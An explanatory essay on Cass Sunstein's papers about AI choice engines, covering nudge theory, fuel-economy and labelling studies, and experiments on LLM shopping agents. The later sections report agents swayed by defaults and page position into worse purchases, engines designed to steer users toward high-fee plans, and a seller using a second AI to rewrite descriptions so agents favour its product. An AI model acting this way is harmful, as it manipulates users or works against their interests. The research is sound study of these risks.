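# Cass Sunstein on choice engines and paternalistic AI

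## From nudges to choice engines

Cass Sunstein is a professor at Harvard Law School and the co-author, with the economist Richard Thaler, of *Nudge*, a 2008 book about how the presentation of options affects what people choose. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Since 2024 he has written a series of papers about "choice engines," which are tools, often powered by artificial intelligence, that use facts about a person to recommend what to buy or sign up for. Sunstein thinks these tools could make up for what people don't know and correct some of their predictable mistakes, while leaving them free to ignore the advice. He calls some of the tools paternalistic, a word that he and Thaler have been trying to rehabilitate since 2003.

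### Nudges and libertarian paternalism

Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, defaults and labels. A cafeteria has to put the fruit somewhere, and where it goes affects how much fruit people eat. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behavior without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. They add that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning or taxing junk food is not.

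Their standard example is the American workplace retirement account, the 401(k). New employees used to have to complete a form to join, whereas under automatic enrollment the employer signs up everyone who doesn't opt out. Both designs offer the same options and information, and differ only in what happens to someone who does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which the switch raised initial enrollment from 49 to 86 percent. Part of that gain comes from people joining earlier, since most employees whose company matches their contributions eventually join under either design.

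Thaler and Sunstein call this kind of policy libertarian paternalism, which means steering people toward what makes their lives go better while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The employer is paternalistic because it picks the default for the employees' own good, and libertarian because anyone can leave. When critics say employers should stay out of it, Thaler and Sunstein reply that they can't, because opt-in is also a default, and making everyone tick yes or no is a third design, which many employees would rather be spared. This shows that the employer will influence the outcome whatever it does, but not that it has to be paternalistic. By Thaler and Sunstein's own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if someone selects it in order to make people better off, and an employer could pick a default because it costs less to run.

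Thaler and Sunstein require the steering to make choosers better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, illustrates this with Edna, a professor who thinks her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to joining. When the university switches to automatic enrollment, Edna stays in and is glad. Similarly, a GPS device picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen, so it is paternalistic about means but not about ends.

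The condition is less useful to a designer when people have no settled preference beforehand. Sunstein imagines that Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap Bronze health plan and likes it. If the default had been the expensive Gold plan, she would have liked that too. Mary would judge herself better off under either default, so her judgment can't decide between them, and Sunstein concedes that the designer then needs some direct inquiry into welfare. He still thinks the condition excludes some defaults, such as one that Mary came to dislike. Her case matters for choice engines because people will often turn to one when they don't know what they want.

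Three more terms recur in Sunstein's papers. A behavioral bias systematically leads people away from the choices that would best serve their own ends. His favorite example is present bias, which means giving one's future welfare less weight than a reasonable discount rate would justify. An internality is a harm that a person's choice does to their future self, such as ten years of high electricity bills from a cheap refrigerator. An externality is a harm that the choice does to other people, such as the pollution from generating that electricity.

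### What a choice engine is

Thaler was using the phrase "choice engine" in a narrower sense by 2012. In *Smart Disclosure*, a set of slides on consumer finance, he proposed that companies give customers their own usage data in machine-readable form. Customers could then upload the file with one click to a choice engine, an independent website that would compare products. A borrower might upload a mortgage offer and get back a warning about its dangerous features, along with alternatives suited to their income and credit score. Thaler and Sunstein kept this meaning in the 2021 edition of *Nudge*, where they presented choice engines as something better disclosure rules would make possible.

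Sunstein's later definition no longer depends on disclosed data. In his 2024 draft of *Brave New World?*, which a law journal published the next year, a choice engine is a tool, usually online, that lets people provide some information about themselves and their preferences and then recommends one or more options. For example, you could ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for at least eight hours on a charge, and the engine would return a set of options.

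That example doesn't need AI. A filter on a product table could do it, and so could a fixed rule like the one Sunstein sketches, that people with certain characteristics typically prefer laptops X, Y and Z, in that order. He cites a pet-food company's online dog breed selector. He also says many employers already run something like a choice engine when they use what they know about their staff to choose a default retirement plan.

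A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) lets people describe their situation and preferences in their own words. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked what breed to get. It listed eight breeds, with a line or two on the temperament of each. Sunstein, who knows dogs and likes Labradors best, thought the answer was excellent. He also asked for mid-size cars with good fuel economy and got seven suggestions.

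With a general chatbot, the user can describe a situation in ordinary words and refine the request in later replies, and nobody has to build separate tools for dogs and cars. But the laptop form collects a budget before it returns anything, while ChatGPT recommended seven cars without first collecting one. Three were hybrids rated at 48 to 52 miles per gallon, and the other four were rated at 29 to 32. ChatGPT did invite the user to supply more preferences at the end of its answer. Sunstein used single prompts and judged the answers by his own impressions, so these tests show that a general chatbot can act as a choice engine but provide very little evidence of how well it does so.

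### How strongly an engine can steer

Sunstein uses retirement plans to illustrate a range of choice engines, from non-paternalistic to highly paternalistic. He doesn't check each one against the definition of a nudge, but not all of them meet it.

The weakest kind of choice engine returns a menu. Sunstein doesn't count this as paternalistic, since it only offers options that fit the facts about the chooser. The menu can still nudge, because its items have to appear in some order. Employees may well choose different funds if the list starts with the lowest fees than if it starts with the highest past returns.

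Sunstein says that employers who offer a set of plans should omit the unsuitable ones. This restricts choice more than it seems to. When a laptop site omits bad laptops, the omission is only a nudge, because the shopper can quickly find them elsewhere. But employees can choose funds for their workplace plan only from the employer's menu, so leaving a fund out in effect forbids it.

The next kind of engine recommends one option or makes it the default. These seem to be the "mildly paternalistic" engines that Sunstein mentions but doesn't describe. He says an employer could reasonably enroll each worker in the plan most likely to improve that worker's well-being, given everything relevant the employer knows, so that people in their thirties and people in their sixties start in different plans. This is Edna's automatic enrollment with a default that varies from person to person, and it is plainly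 a nudge as long as switching is quick and free. Sunstein admits that it might be daunting to pick the right plan for, say, a risk-averse man of fifty with two children and a salary of $150,000, though he thinks many plans can at least be ruled out.

A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of certain choices, such as plans with high fees. It might display information about the fees, ask "are you sure you want to?", or require several clicks. Sunstein calls such devices "light patterns", in contrast to the "dark patterns" that websites use to trap customers in things they don't want. Displaying the information is a nudge, since disclosure and warnings have always been on Thaler and Sunstein's list of nudges. A single "are you sure?" query seems to be one too.

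The extra clicks are a borderline case, and Thaler and Sunstein's earlier writing contains conflicting standards for judging them. In 2003 they considered moving a cafeteria's desserts to a separate location, so that diners would have to get up again after the meal. They called this more intrusive than putting the fruit first, but accepted it provided that the desserts weren't hard to find and no choice was forbidden. A few clicks easily meet that standard. *Nudge* sets a stricter one, that choices must not be "significantly burdened". In *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, a blog post about the book, Sunstein described many of its proposals as "one-click paternalism", which people can escape at minimal burden or cost. Yet Sunstein himself calls the barriers in a moderately paternalistic engine "nontrivial", and it is hard to see how such barriers could also be escaped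 with so little burden or cost.

In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, such as paperwork, that takes people's time or money. Friction that protects someone from a terrible plan may be justified, and therefore not sludge, but whether it is a nudge depends on how hard it is to avoid, whatever the reason for it. Counting clicks isn't enough to decide this, since Sunstein warns that behavioral biases and overstretched attention can make friction more harmful than institutions expect. Four clicks are trivial for a confident investor but may stop someone who already finds the form confusing. Probably the most one can say is that a confirmation screen is a nudge, a long series of obstacles isn't, and Sunstein hasn't said where the line between them falls.

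A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan except the one it selects, or makes the alternatives extremely hard to get. It is neither a nudge nor libertarian paternalism, because it removes all or nearly all freedom to choose otherwise. Sunstein still counts it as a choice engine. He argues for a high degree of freedom of choice, but he doesn't make that freedom part of the definition.

### What the designer still has to decide

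Sunstein leaves much of the design open, even for engines that preserve freedom of choice. A car-buying engine could present three options as Good, Better and Best, with a short explanation of the ranking, or it could show a single car labeled "Best For You" and reveal the others only on request. Both formally preserve choice, but the second relies much more on the user's inertia, since seeing any alternative takes an extra step.

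A similar decision concerns how much information to give users. Sunstein imagines a "Keep It Simple" engine with a few options and a few facts, and a "Tell Me Everything" engine with full information. Users could pick between them, or the AI could assign each user a default based on its estimate of what that person would choose if informed and free of behavioral biases. Assigning that default would itself be a nudge, and it would come before any nudge about cars.

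The most consequential decision is whether an engine's rankings should include externalities, such as the harm from carbon emissions, by default or only when the user asks. Suppose, as Sunstein does for simplicity, that a ton of emissions does $100 of damage. If one car would emit two tons a year more than another, the engine would add $2,000 more to its cost over ten years, ignoring discounting. That could easily reverse the order of two similar cars. When Sunstein gave ChatGPT a prompt about greenhouse gases and the social cost of carbon, it recommended an electric Tesla Model 3 first. The earlier list had begun with a hybrid Toyota Camry. But ChatGPT didn't put a dollar figure on any car's emissions, as the engine Sunstein has in mind would.

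Counting externalities also changes the justification for steering buyers. A default that favors the cleaner car may still be a nudge, but insofar as it protects other people, it isn't paternalism, and the test is no longer whether the buyer ends up better off by their own standards. If an engine's ranking included the harm from carbon emissions, labeling the top car "Best For You" would misdescribe the ranking. Sunstein also suggests showing the rankings with and without externalities, which avoids this problem by letting the buyer see the difference.

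### The papers, 2024 to 2026

Sunstein developed the proposal over about two years in papers that overlap heavily. He posted the first, *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024), in May of that year. It already contained the main idea, that AI-powered engines could help people save money or time, or protect their health or safety, when they choose things like cars and appliances. Sunstein also worried there that self-interested companies or biased AI could do the reverse. The second, *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. Its abstract leaves out externalities and puts more weight on personalization. Sunstein later called the paper a brisk, preliminary account.

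The long version is *Brave New World?* (2025), in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*. In it, Sunstein discusses the engines as tools that the law might authorize or even require. He also returns to externalities, claims explicitly that the engines can preserve autonomy, and calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. His book *Manipulation*, published in August 2025, includes a chapter on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence: Promise and Threat*. The chapter's summary repeats the abstract of *Brave New World?* almost word for word, so the main novelty is that it appears in a book about manipulation, which such engines would make easier.

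*Liberal AI*, which Sunstein posted in February 2026, grounds the proposal in political philosophy. It adds respect for individual dignity to the list of things choice engines can achieve, ties freedom of choice to the arguments of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, and states that illiberal AI already exists. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI scheduled a lecture by Sunstein under the same title for May 22, 2026. The lecture's abstract went beyond consumer choice. Sunstein thinks AI can help overcome the human errors behind discrimination and unfairness, but not randomness and contingency.

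## When Sunstein thinks steering is justified

Sunstein argues that a choice engine should steer people when doing so improves their welfare. His argument needs four premises, though he doesn't list them this way: people make mistakes by their own standards; the mistakes differ from person to person; an engine can tell who is making which mistake; and steering that people can refuse changes the choices of those making mistakes without affecting everyone else. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

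### Do people make mistakes by their own lights?

Sunstein's main example is fuel economy, because a car buyer pays for the car now and for the fuel over many years. He relies on an estimate from *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021), which studied a correction to official fuel economy ratings. In November 2012, after an audit by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. Because the ratings changed immediately while the cars stayed the same, Gillingham and colleagues could measure how much buyers care about the rating itself. Using records of new-car sales across the United States, they found that prices of the affected models fell by 1.2 percent, or just under $300. They estimated that buyers treat $1.00 of future fuel costs, discounted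 at 4 percent a year, as if it added only $0.16 to $0.39 to the purchase price.

Suppose a more efficient car costs $800 extra and saves $250 a year for ten years. At a 4 percent discount rate, the savings are worth about $2,028, so the car is a good deal. But a buyer like the ones in this study values the savings at only $324 to $791, so they decline the car and end up $1,228 worse off.

A buyer at the top of the range only just declines the efficient car, and most other estimates are higher. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013) studied how the prices of new and used cars respond to gasoline prices, and Sallee, West and Fan (2016) compared used cars with different odometer readings at auction. Both groups' estimates are close to $1.00, which means buyers take nearly full account of fuel costs. Gillingham and colleagues also list American estimates of $0.72, $0.54 and, in one study, mostly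 below $0.30. A buyer at $0.72 would value the savings at $1,460 and choose the efficient car.

Allcott and Knittel (2019) found that informing car buyers about fuel costs didn't change what they bought. This suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem, but it doesn't rule out present bias, which information may not correct. Sunstein also cites John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's suggestion that people respond well to gasoline prices, which they see every time they fill up, and less well to unfamiliar technology such as hybrid engines. That could reconcile some of the findings, but it is a hypothesis.

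Even the low estimate doesn't show what mistake buyers are making. Gillingham and colleagues use "myopia" to cover inattention, false beliefs and present bias, and can't say how much each contributes. The economist Robert Sugden suggests that buyers may not be making a mistake, since they also rely on their own driving experience and may reasonably distrust official ratings. Sunstein (2021), in *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, dismisses this as an attempt to explain the finding away, and says that someone might want to test it. Neither side has done so. Sugden's point is a real difficulty for this study, because people who never trusted the sticker would react weakly when it changed, however much they cared about fuel. In the same reply, Sunstein says it is still unsettled whether buyers err, though he thinks the idea that they do has significant support.

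Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi, two economists whom Sunstein cites, object to counting fuel savings as a benefit of regulation. They argue that the savings are private, and that someone who passes up an efficient car may prefer a faster or safer one, so there is no market failure to fix. The objection matters because savings at the pump made up $529 billion of the $633 billion in projected benefits when the Obama administration tightened fuel economy standards in 2012. Sunstein answers that the savings should count if buyers are failing to pursue their own interests. The dispute therefore depends on the same contested evidence, and on whether government engineers have overlooked something that buyers lose when cars become more efficient.

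Sunstein also assumes that rational people should add up the well-being of their present and future selves, with some discount because they might die and because money can earn a return. John might instead regard next year's John as a different person who deserves less of his attention, in which case ignoring next year's fuel bills wouldn't be a mistake. But this objection might not help Sunstein's opponents, because present John would then be imposing costs on another person, which is the standard reason for intervening.

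### Why an average effect is not a welfare effect

Suppose 100 people face a choice. Fifty are making a mistake and would each gain $100 by switching options. The other fifty are choosing well and would each lose $40 by switching. A warning label gets 10 of the people making a mistake and 30 of the others to switch. The label has changed behavior in the intended direction, but the gains total $1,000 and the losses $1,200, so people are $200 worse off overall. A choice engine that gets 40 of the people making a mistake and 5 of the others to switch produces $4,000 in gains and $200 in losses, for a net gain of $3,800.

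Let *p* be the chance that a person moved by the steering was making a mistake. On average, moving someone gains *p* × $100 and loses (1 − *p*) × $40, so steering does more good than harm when *p* is greater than 40/(100 + 40), or about 29 percent. In general, *p* has to exceed loss/(gain + loss). If the people who choose well would lose only $5, the threshold falls to about 5 percent, which is why steering is easier to justify when its mistakes do little harm.

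This rule applies to the people an intervention moves, not to the whole population. The label moves 40 people, and only 10 of them, or 25 percent, were erring. That is below 29 percent, so the label does harm even though half of the 100 people err. The engine moves 45 people, and 40 of them, or 89 percent, were erring.

Real labels are sometimes uncomfortably similar to the one in the example. In *Welfare effects of nudges*, Thunström (2019) asked 417 Americans to imagine choosing between two pasta dishes at a restaurant, where each person's favorite always had 1,000 calories and the other dish had 500. People who didn't see the calorie counts would pay an average of $6.10 extra for their favorite, and people who did would pay $4.65. But the counts didn't lower what the third of participants with the least self-control around food would pay ($5.15 without the counts and $5.34 with them),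 while the third with the most self-control went from $6.70 to $4.43.

Thunström also asked what people would pay to see the calorie counts. The average was 39 cents, but 22 percent would have paid at least 30 cents *not* to see them, and people with low self-control tended to value them less. So the label seems to be bad for many of the diners it is supposed to help, even though the average diner benefits. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact dollar amounts, because the meals were imaginary and the subgroups were small.

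In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (2022), Allcott, Cohen and colleagues had 2,619 people choose between their favorite sodas and sugar-free substitutes at various prices, first without labels and then, for most participants, with one of three labels. About a fifth of participants received a 12-pack they had chosen. On average, the labels cut what people would pay for the sugary drink by $0.43 per 12-pack. A graphic health warning had the largest average effect, but its effect was almost three times smaller on people who said they "definitely" drank more soda than they should. The average participant would also have paid about $1 to avoid the graphic warning on a 12-pack.

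In a parallel experiment, 1,267 car owners chose between hypothetical leases on sedans that get 23 and 30 miles per gallon. Fuel economy labels reduced what they would pay for the less efficient car by $59 a year on average. The effect varied widely between people and had no detectable relationship to how much they undervalued fuel costs.

Allcott and colleagues explain why this matters with a formula. Let *b* be the amount by which a person overvalues the worse product, and *t* the change that a label makes to what they would pay for it, which is usually negative. In the simplest case, with no taxes, no markups and no one minding the label, the welfare lost to bad choices is proportional to the average of (*b* + *t*)², which equals:

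(mean of *b* + *t*)² + variance of *b* + 2 × covariance of *b* and *t* + variance of *t*

The label's average effect enters only through the first term. The covariance term reduces the loss if the label has the biggest effect on the most biased people, and increases it if the label mostly affects people who were already choosing well. The last term is the noise a label adds because its effect varies from person to person. By their best estimates, the drink labels slightly improve welfare if there is no soda tax and reduce it if the government has already set the ideal tax. The fuel economy labels reduce it in both cases. They don't expect these exact estimates to hold outside their experiments, but they suspect the general problem is common.

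Home energy reports, which give households information about their energy use, show the same split. Sunstein cites work by Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler in which people would on average pay something to receive the reports, though some would pay not to. He concludes that sending them only to people who want and would benefit from them could do much more good. The same reasoning leads him to choice engines, which don't have to treat everyone alike as a label on a can does.

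### Can an engine tell who is making a mistake?

To target its advice, an engine needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Sunstein's standard is what a person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and were free of behavioral biases. In *‘Come on, man!’* he suggests looking for evidence in the choices people actually make under good conditions: when irrelevant changes in presentation don't sway them, when they are well informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as present bias or unrealistic optimism, and when they attend to everything that matters rather than just one or two features.

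Sunstein calls this approach Hayekian, after Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little planners know compared with the people they plan for. Sunstein's own view is slightly different. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should presume in favor of informed and sufficiently unbiased choices, but that evidence about welfare can rebut this presumption. For example, people's choices might lead to an early death and give them too little in return. He urges great caution in rebutting the presumption, because reasonable people care about different things.

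The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman think the whole enterprise fails. As Sunstein reports their view, nobody can know what an informed, unbiased version of someone would choose, because people differ too much and much of the relevant knowledge is local to each person. He replies that this is dogmatic and that some cases are easy, citing GPS devices, reminders and automatic enrollment. He also points to a growing body of research that tries to measure people's mistakes directly. But he concedes that he hasn't addressed the specific knowledge problems they raise, and says doing so wasn't his purpose.

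I think the easy cases show that the objection is too broad, but they don't settle much about choice engines. A GPS device works well because the driver enters the destination. When someone rejects an efficient car, a choice engine has to infer whether they are neglecting the fuel bill or just prefer the other car.

The car experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests one way to do that. The researchers asked people how much they would pay to lease each car if gasoline were free, and then subtracted the fuel costs. Suppose that, with free fuel, a driver would pay $2,700 a year for the 23-mpg car and $2,500 for the 30-mpg car. Fuel actually costs $1,850 a year for the first and $1,450 for the second, so by the driver's own valuations the 30-mpg car is better by $200 a year. If the driver offers $100 more for the 23-mpg car, they are overvaluing it by $300. A choice engine could ask the same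 questions in under a minute, and the driver wouldn't need to explain why they like either car.

This works because the neglected part of the decision is arithmetic. Soda has no equivalent calculation, since no one can compute how much of a person's soda drinking comes from poor self-control rather than taste. Allcott and colleagues had to infer bias from a nutrition quiz and from people's answers to a question about drinking too much soda, and they describe the assumptions behind this as strong. Even for cars, the individual estimates were noisy, with an average bias of $135 a year and a standard deviation of $735. An engine would need better data to estimate any one person's bias reliably. The knowledge objection is therefore weak where an engine can take someone's tastes as given and do the arithmetic, but much stronger where the suspected mistake is in the tastes themselves.

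### Does steering move the right people?

An engine that correctly identifies a mistake still has to change what the person does, and researchers disagree about how well nudges do that. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found a respectable average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalyzed the same data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish studies that find effects, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The reanalysis also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

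DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided publication bias in *RCTs to Scale* by collecting all the trials from two large American nudge units, published or not. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behavior by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The 1.4-point figure is small but not zero, and it is probably the best single estimate of what a typical government nudge does.

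Later evidence has also made automatic enrollment look weaker, even though defaults are usually thought to be the strongest nudges. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed nine workplace retirement plans and estimated that automatic enrollment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. The effect is small partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money.

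These averages give little information about who changes their choice. Sunstein worries that automatic enrollment could have no effect on the people who benefit, because they would have joined anyway, while harming people who ought to leave but don't get around to it. An opt-out protects people who would choose well only if they use it, and inertia makes them less likely to. Personalizing the default should reduce this problem because fewer people would need to opt out.

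The closest thing to a test of personalization in these studies is a fuel-cost label that Allcott and colleagues calculated from each driver's own mileage and gasoline price. The label should have had more effect on people who drive a lot. The estimates leaned that way, but the difference was far from statistically significant. An engine that ranks cars or sets a default might do better than a label. Still, this premise has the least support of the four. There is decent evidence that steering can change some people's choices, but very little that personalized steering mainly affects the people who make mistakes.

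### When to use a mandate, a nudge or nothing

In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) proposed a "first (and only) law" of behaviorally informed regulation. He argued that when people make mistakes that harm only themselves, the best response is usually a nudge, because people differ and governments also make mistakes. He allowed exceptions based on costs and benefits.

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) distinguishes coercive paternalists, who favor mandates and bans; libertarian paternalists like himself; and antipaternalists, who would at most teach people to choose better. He thinks each camp is right under some conditions. Nudges often do better than coercion when people differ. The case for coercion gets stronger when all or most people make mistakes. When people differ but are well informed and unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone.

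In the invented example from earlier, the gain from moving someone who errs is $100, and the loss from moving someone who doesn't is $40. The engine again moves 80 percent of the people who err and 10 percent of the others, while a mandate moves everyone.

| People who err, out of 100 | Do nothing | Choice engine | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$400 | −$4,000 |
| 50 | $0 | $3,800 | $3,000 |
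| 90 | $0 | $7,160 | $8,600 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best if fewer than 5 people in 100 err, the engine is best from 5 to 64, and the mandate is best from 65 upward. The engine's advantage in the middle range depends on persuasion as well as accuracy. If 50 people err and the engine wrongly moves 5 of the others, it has to move at least 33 of the 50 to beat the mandate. An engine that never gave bad advice but persuaded only 10 of the 50 would gain $1,000, a third of what the mandate achieves. Most nudges have small effects, which seems to me the main reason to doubt that engines will outperform mandates where mistakes are common and costly.

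Sunstein doesn't rule out mandates in such cases. He endorses compulsory seatbelts and social security in the newsletter post *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, and says that supporters of nudges might accept other mandates if the evidence is very strong.

Fuel economy is a harder case. Sunstein argues that standards could be justified if enough buyers neglect fuel costs, since the standards would save those buyers money as well as cut pollution. He thinks standards might have higher net benefits than a carbon tax, although he cites an estimate that they are at least six to fourteen times less cost-effective than a fuel tax at reducing gasoline use. The standards are gentler than the mandate in the table because they set average targets for each automaker's fleet, so buyers can still choose among many cars. They also affect people who would never consult a choice engine.

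But a standard can't account for how much each person drives. The car that costs $800 extra saves a typical driver $2,028, but someone who drives a quarter as far would save only $507, and would lose $293 by buying it. If standards push up the price of every car, that person pays for technology they will hardly use. A choice engine could use mileage to recommend the cheaper car to this driver and the efficient one to a neighbor with a long commute. If buyers ignored the harm to others, it would do less about pollution than a standard, so Sunstein suggests that engines could work alongside a carbon tax.

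## Biased engines and self-interested designers

The case for steering assumes that the engine is competent and serves the user's interests, and Sunstein takes neither for granted. In *Brave New World?*, he gives three warnings. An engine might rely on only a few cues, such as age and income, and so repeat the problems of labels and mandates that treat everyone alike. It might have behavioral biases, either familiar human ones or new ones. And its designers might seek people's money or time rather than their welfare. According to *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay from the Cosmos Institute, he repeats the last two warnings in *Liberal AI*.

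A choice engine that is biased by mistake can give the same advice as one designed to exploit its users. One of Sunstein's examples is a retirement engine that enrolls workers in a plan with high fees. The engine might give too much weight to last year's returns, or the plan's provider might have built it to collect the fees. The worker loses the same amount either way. But a designer who profits from the bad advice has a reason to hide the problem, while one who made an honest mistake has a reason to fix it once someone points it out.

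### Do AI systems have biases of their own?

Sunstein writes that AI "need not suffer from present bias", but concedes in a footnote that it might. The footnote cites *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, in which Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases known from research on human decisions. The models showed human-like biases in nearly half the tests. The paper circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Both models are now long out of date, but the results still refute the idea that AI advice is unbiased just because it comes from a machine.

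Later researchers have moved from asking models questions to observing their choices. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game that other researchers had designed to study nudges in people. The player chooses among baskets that hold several kinds of prizes, which are worth different numbers of points. Each cell of a table hides how many of one prize a basket holds, and uncovering a cell deducts two points in the basic version. A good player uncovers a few useful cells and then picks a basket. In half of the games with a default, the researchers first offered the basket with the most prizes in total, which the player could accept or decline.

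The eight models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much more susceptible to nudges than human players. Neither telling them to reason step by step nor showing them examples of how people had played fixed this. The default still helped them, raising GPT-4o Mini's average score from 143 points to just under 180, compared with a rise from about 161 to 175 for people. Four of the models ended up with exactly the same average, which is what would happen if they accepted the default every time. Random play earns 150 points and perfect play about 184, so accepting the default was a good strategy. But it worked only because the researchers had chosen a good default, and a designer with other aims could have used the default to lower the models' scores.

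### Shopping agents and the top of the page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to buy something that would suit a typical person. Between trials, they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags to estimate each one's effect separately.

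All three models favored the top row. GPT-4.1 also favored the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to select it, up from 4.5 percent. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could raise the price by about 17 percent.

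Telling the agents to ignore position didn't substantially reduce the position effect. Telling them to prioritize price as well made them more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. The models still favored certain places when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the problem isn't just how they read images.

These results are hard to explain as reasonable guesswork, although a shop's top row might carry some information about quality. Allouah and colleagues ruled out that explanation more clearly in separate trials, where the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, so there was a single right answer. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9 percent of the time when the difference was small. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher in 29 percent of trials.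 Errors became rarer as the differences grew.

The agents did much better when users made specific requests. The newest models in the study made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or to buy a particular color or brand. The bias therefore mostly affects the parts of a choice that the user hasn't specified. This is a problem for choice engines because someone like Mary, who has no settled preference between health plans, would give them almost no specific instructions.

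The study also gives some support to the warning about coarseness. With no information about the shopper, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same Fitbit from a set of eight fitness watches 45 percent of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. The prompt asked for a product to suit a typical person, so some uniformity is unsurprising. But real users also give short prompts, and an engine that responds with the same default watch isn't personalizing its advice. Users who switch to another company's model may get different advice for reasons unrelated to them.

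### The 2026 grocery experiment

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and most recent of these experiments, reported in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They adapted a German study of human shoppers and sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each agent bought six items, such as bread, milk and coffee, and chose between two products for each item, for a total of 21,600 choices.

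A third of the agents saw a neutral page. Another third found one product in each pair already selected, and the rest saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Within each group, half of the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with it set high, so the model worked through intermediate steps before acting. The researchers alternated which product they promoted, so that an agent unaffected by the nudge would pick the promoted product half the time, even if it favored one of the two.

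| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product marked highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges worked on all six models, and the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original study. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges affect agents but doesn't make them more robust.

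That conclusion is too harsh if the satisfaction mark is evidence of quality. The user in this experiment is planning a meal for friends and tells the agent to learn about the products and select its preferred one in each category, without mentioning price, taste or diet. A sensible assistant would buy the milk that other customers liked best. The fact that a product is already selected is much weaker evidence of its quality. On this reading, reasoning improved the agents' judgment both times, because they relied less on an uninformative cue and slightly more on an informative one. The researchers had in fact assigned the marks without regard to quality, but the agents could not have known that.

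Keeping the default could also be a way to break a tie, which would not harm the user if the agents had no preference to override. But suppose every agent would otherwise choose the same one of two breads. Half of the agents find that bread already selected and keep it. For 92 percent of all choices to match the default, 84 percent of the other half must give up the bread they would have chosen. The 50 percent baseline follows from the design whether or not the agents have preferences, so it can't show which case applies.

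The averages also hide large differences between models. With reasoning off, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default in 84 percent of choices. With high reasoning, that fell to 48 percent, so the default no longer had any visible effect. The smaller Gemini model improved less, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of keeping the default reached 100 percent. Reasoning weakened the default mainly in the larger models. The researchers hadn't hypothesized this pattern and treat it as tentative. They also warn that later versions of the models might behave differently.

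The newest experiment shows that agents follow cues set by the shop, but not that this harms users. The evidence of harm comes from Allouah and colleagues' store, where the older models sometimes paid more for an identical product. A better test would give the agent a user with clear preferences and put the default or the satisfaction mark on the product that suits that user less.

None of these three experiments tests present bias, the bias that Sunstein most wants engines to correct. Allouah and colleagues' agents shopped for washing machines, but the researchers varied the price and the reviews, not the running costs. Researchers could easily offer an agent a cheap refrigerator with high electricity bills and an expensive one with low bills, and see whether it compares their total costs without being asked.

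### When the designer profits from the mistake

A seller can take advantage of an engine's biases even if the engine's own designer is honest. In another part of their study, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features or changing the product or its price. This had no statistically significant effect in three quarters of cases, but a large one in the rest, with the biggest gain almost 24 percentage points of market share. A seller who does this has deceived nobody in the ordinary sense, and the user will probably never see the description.

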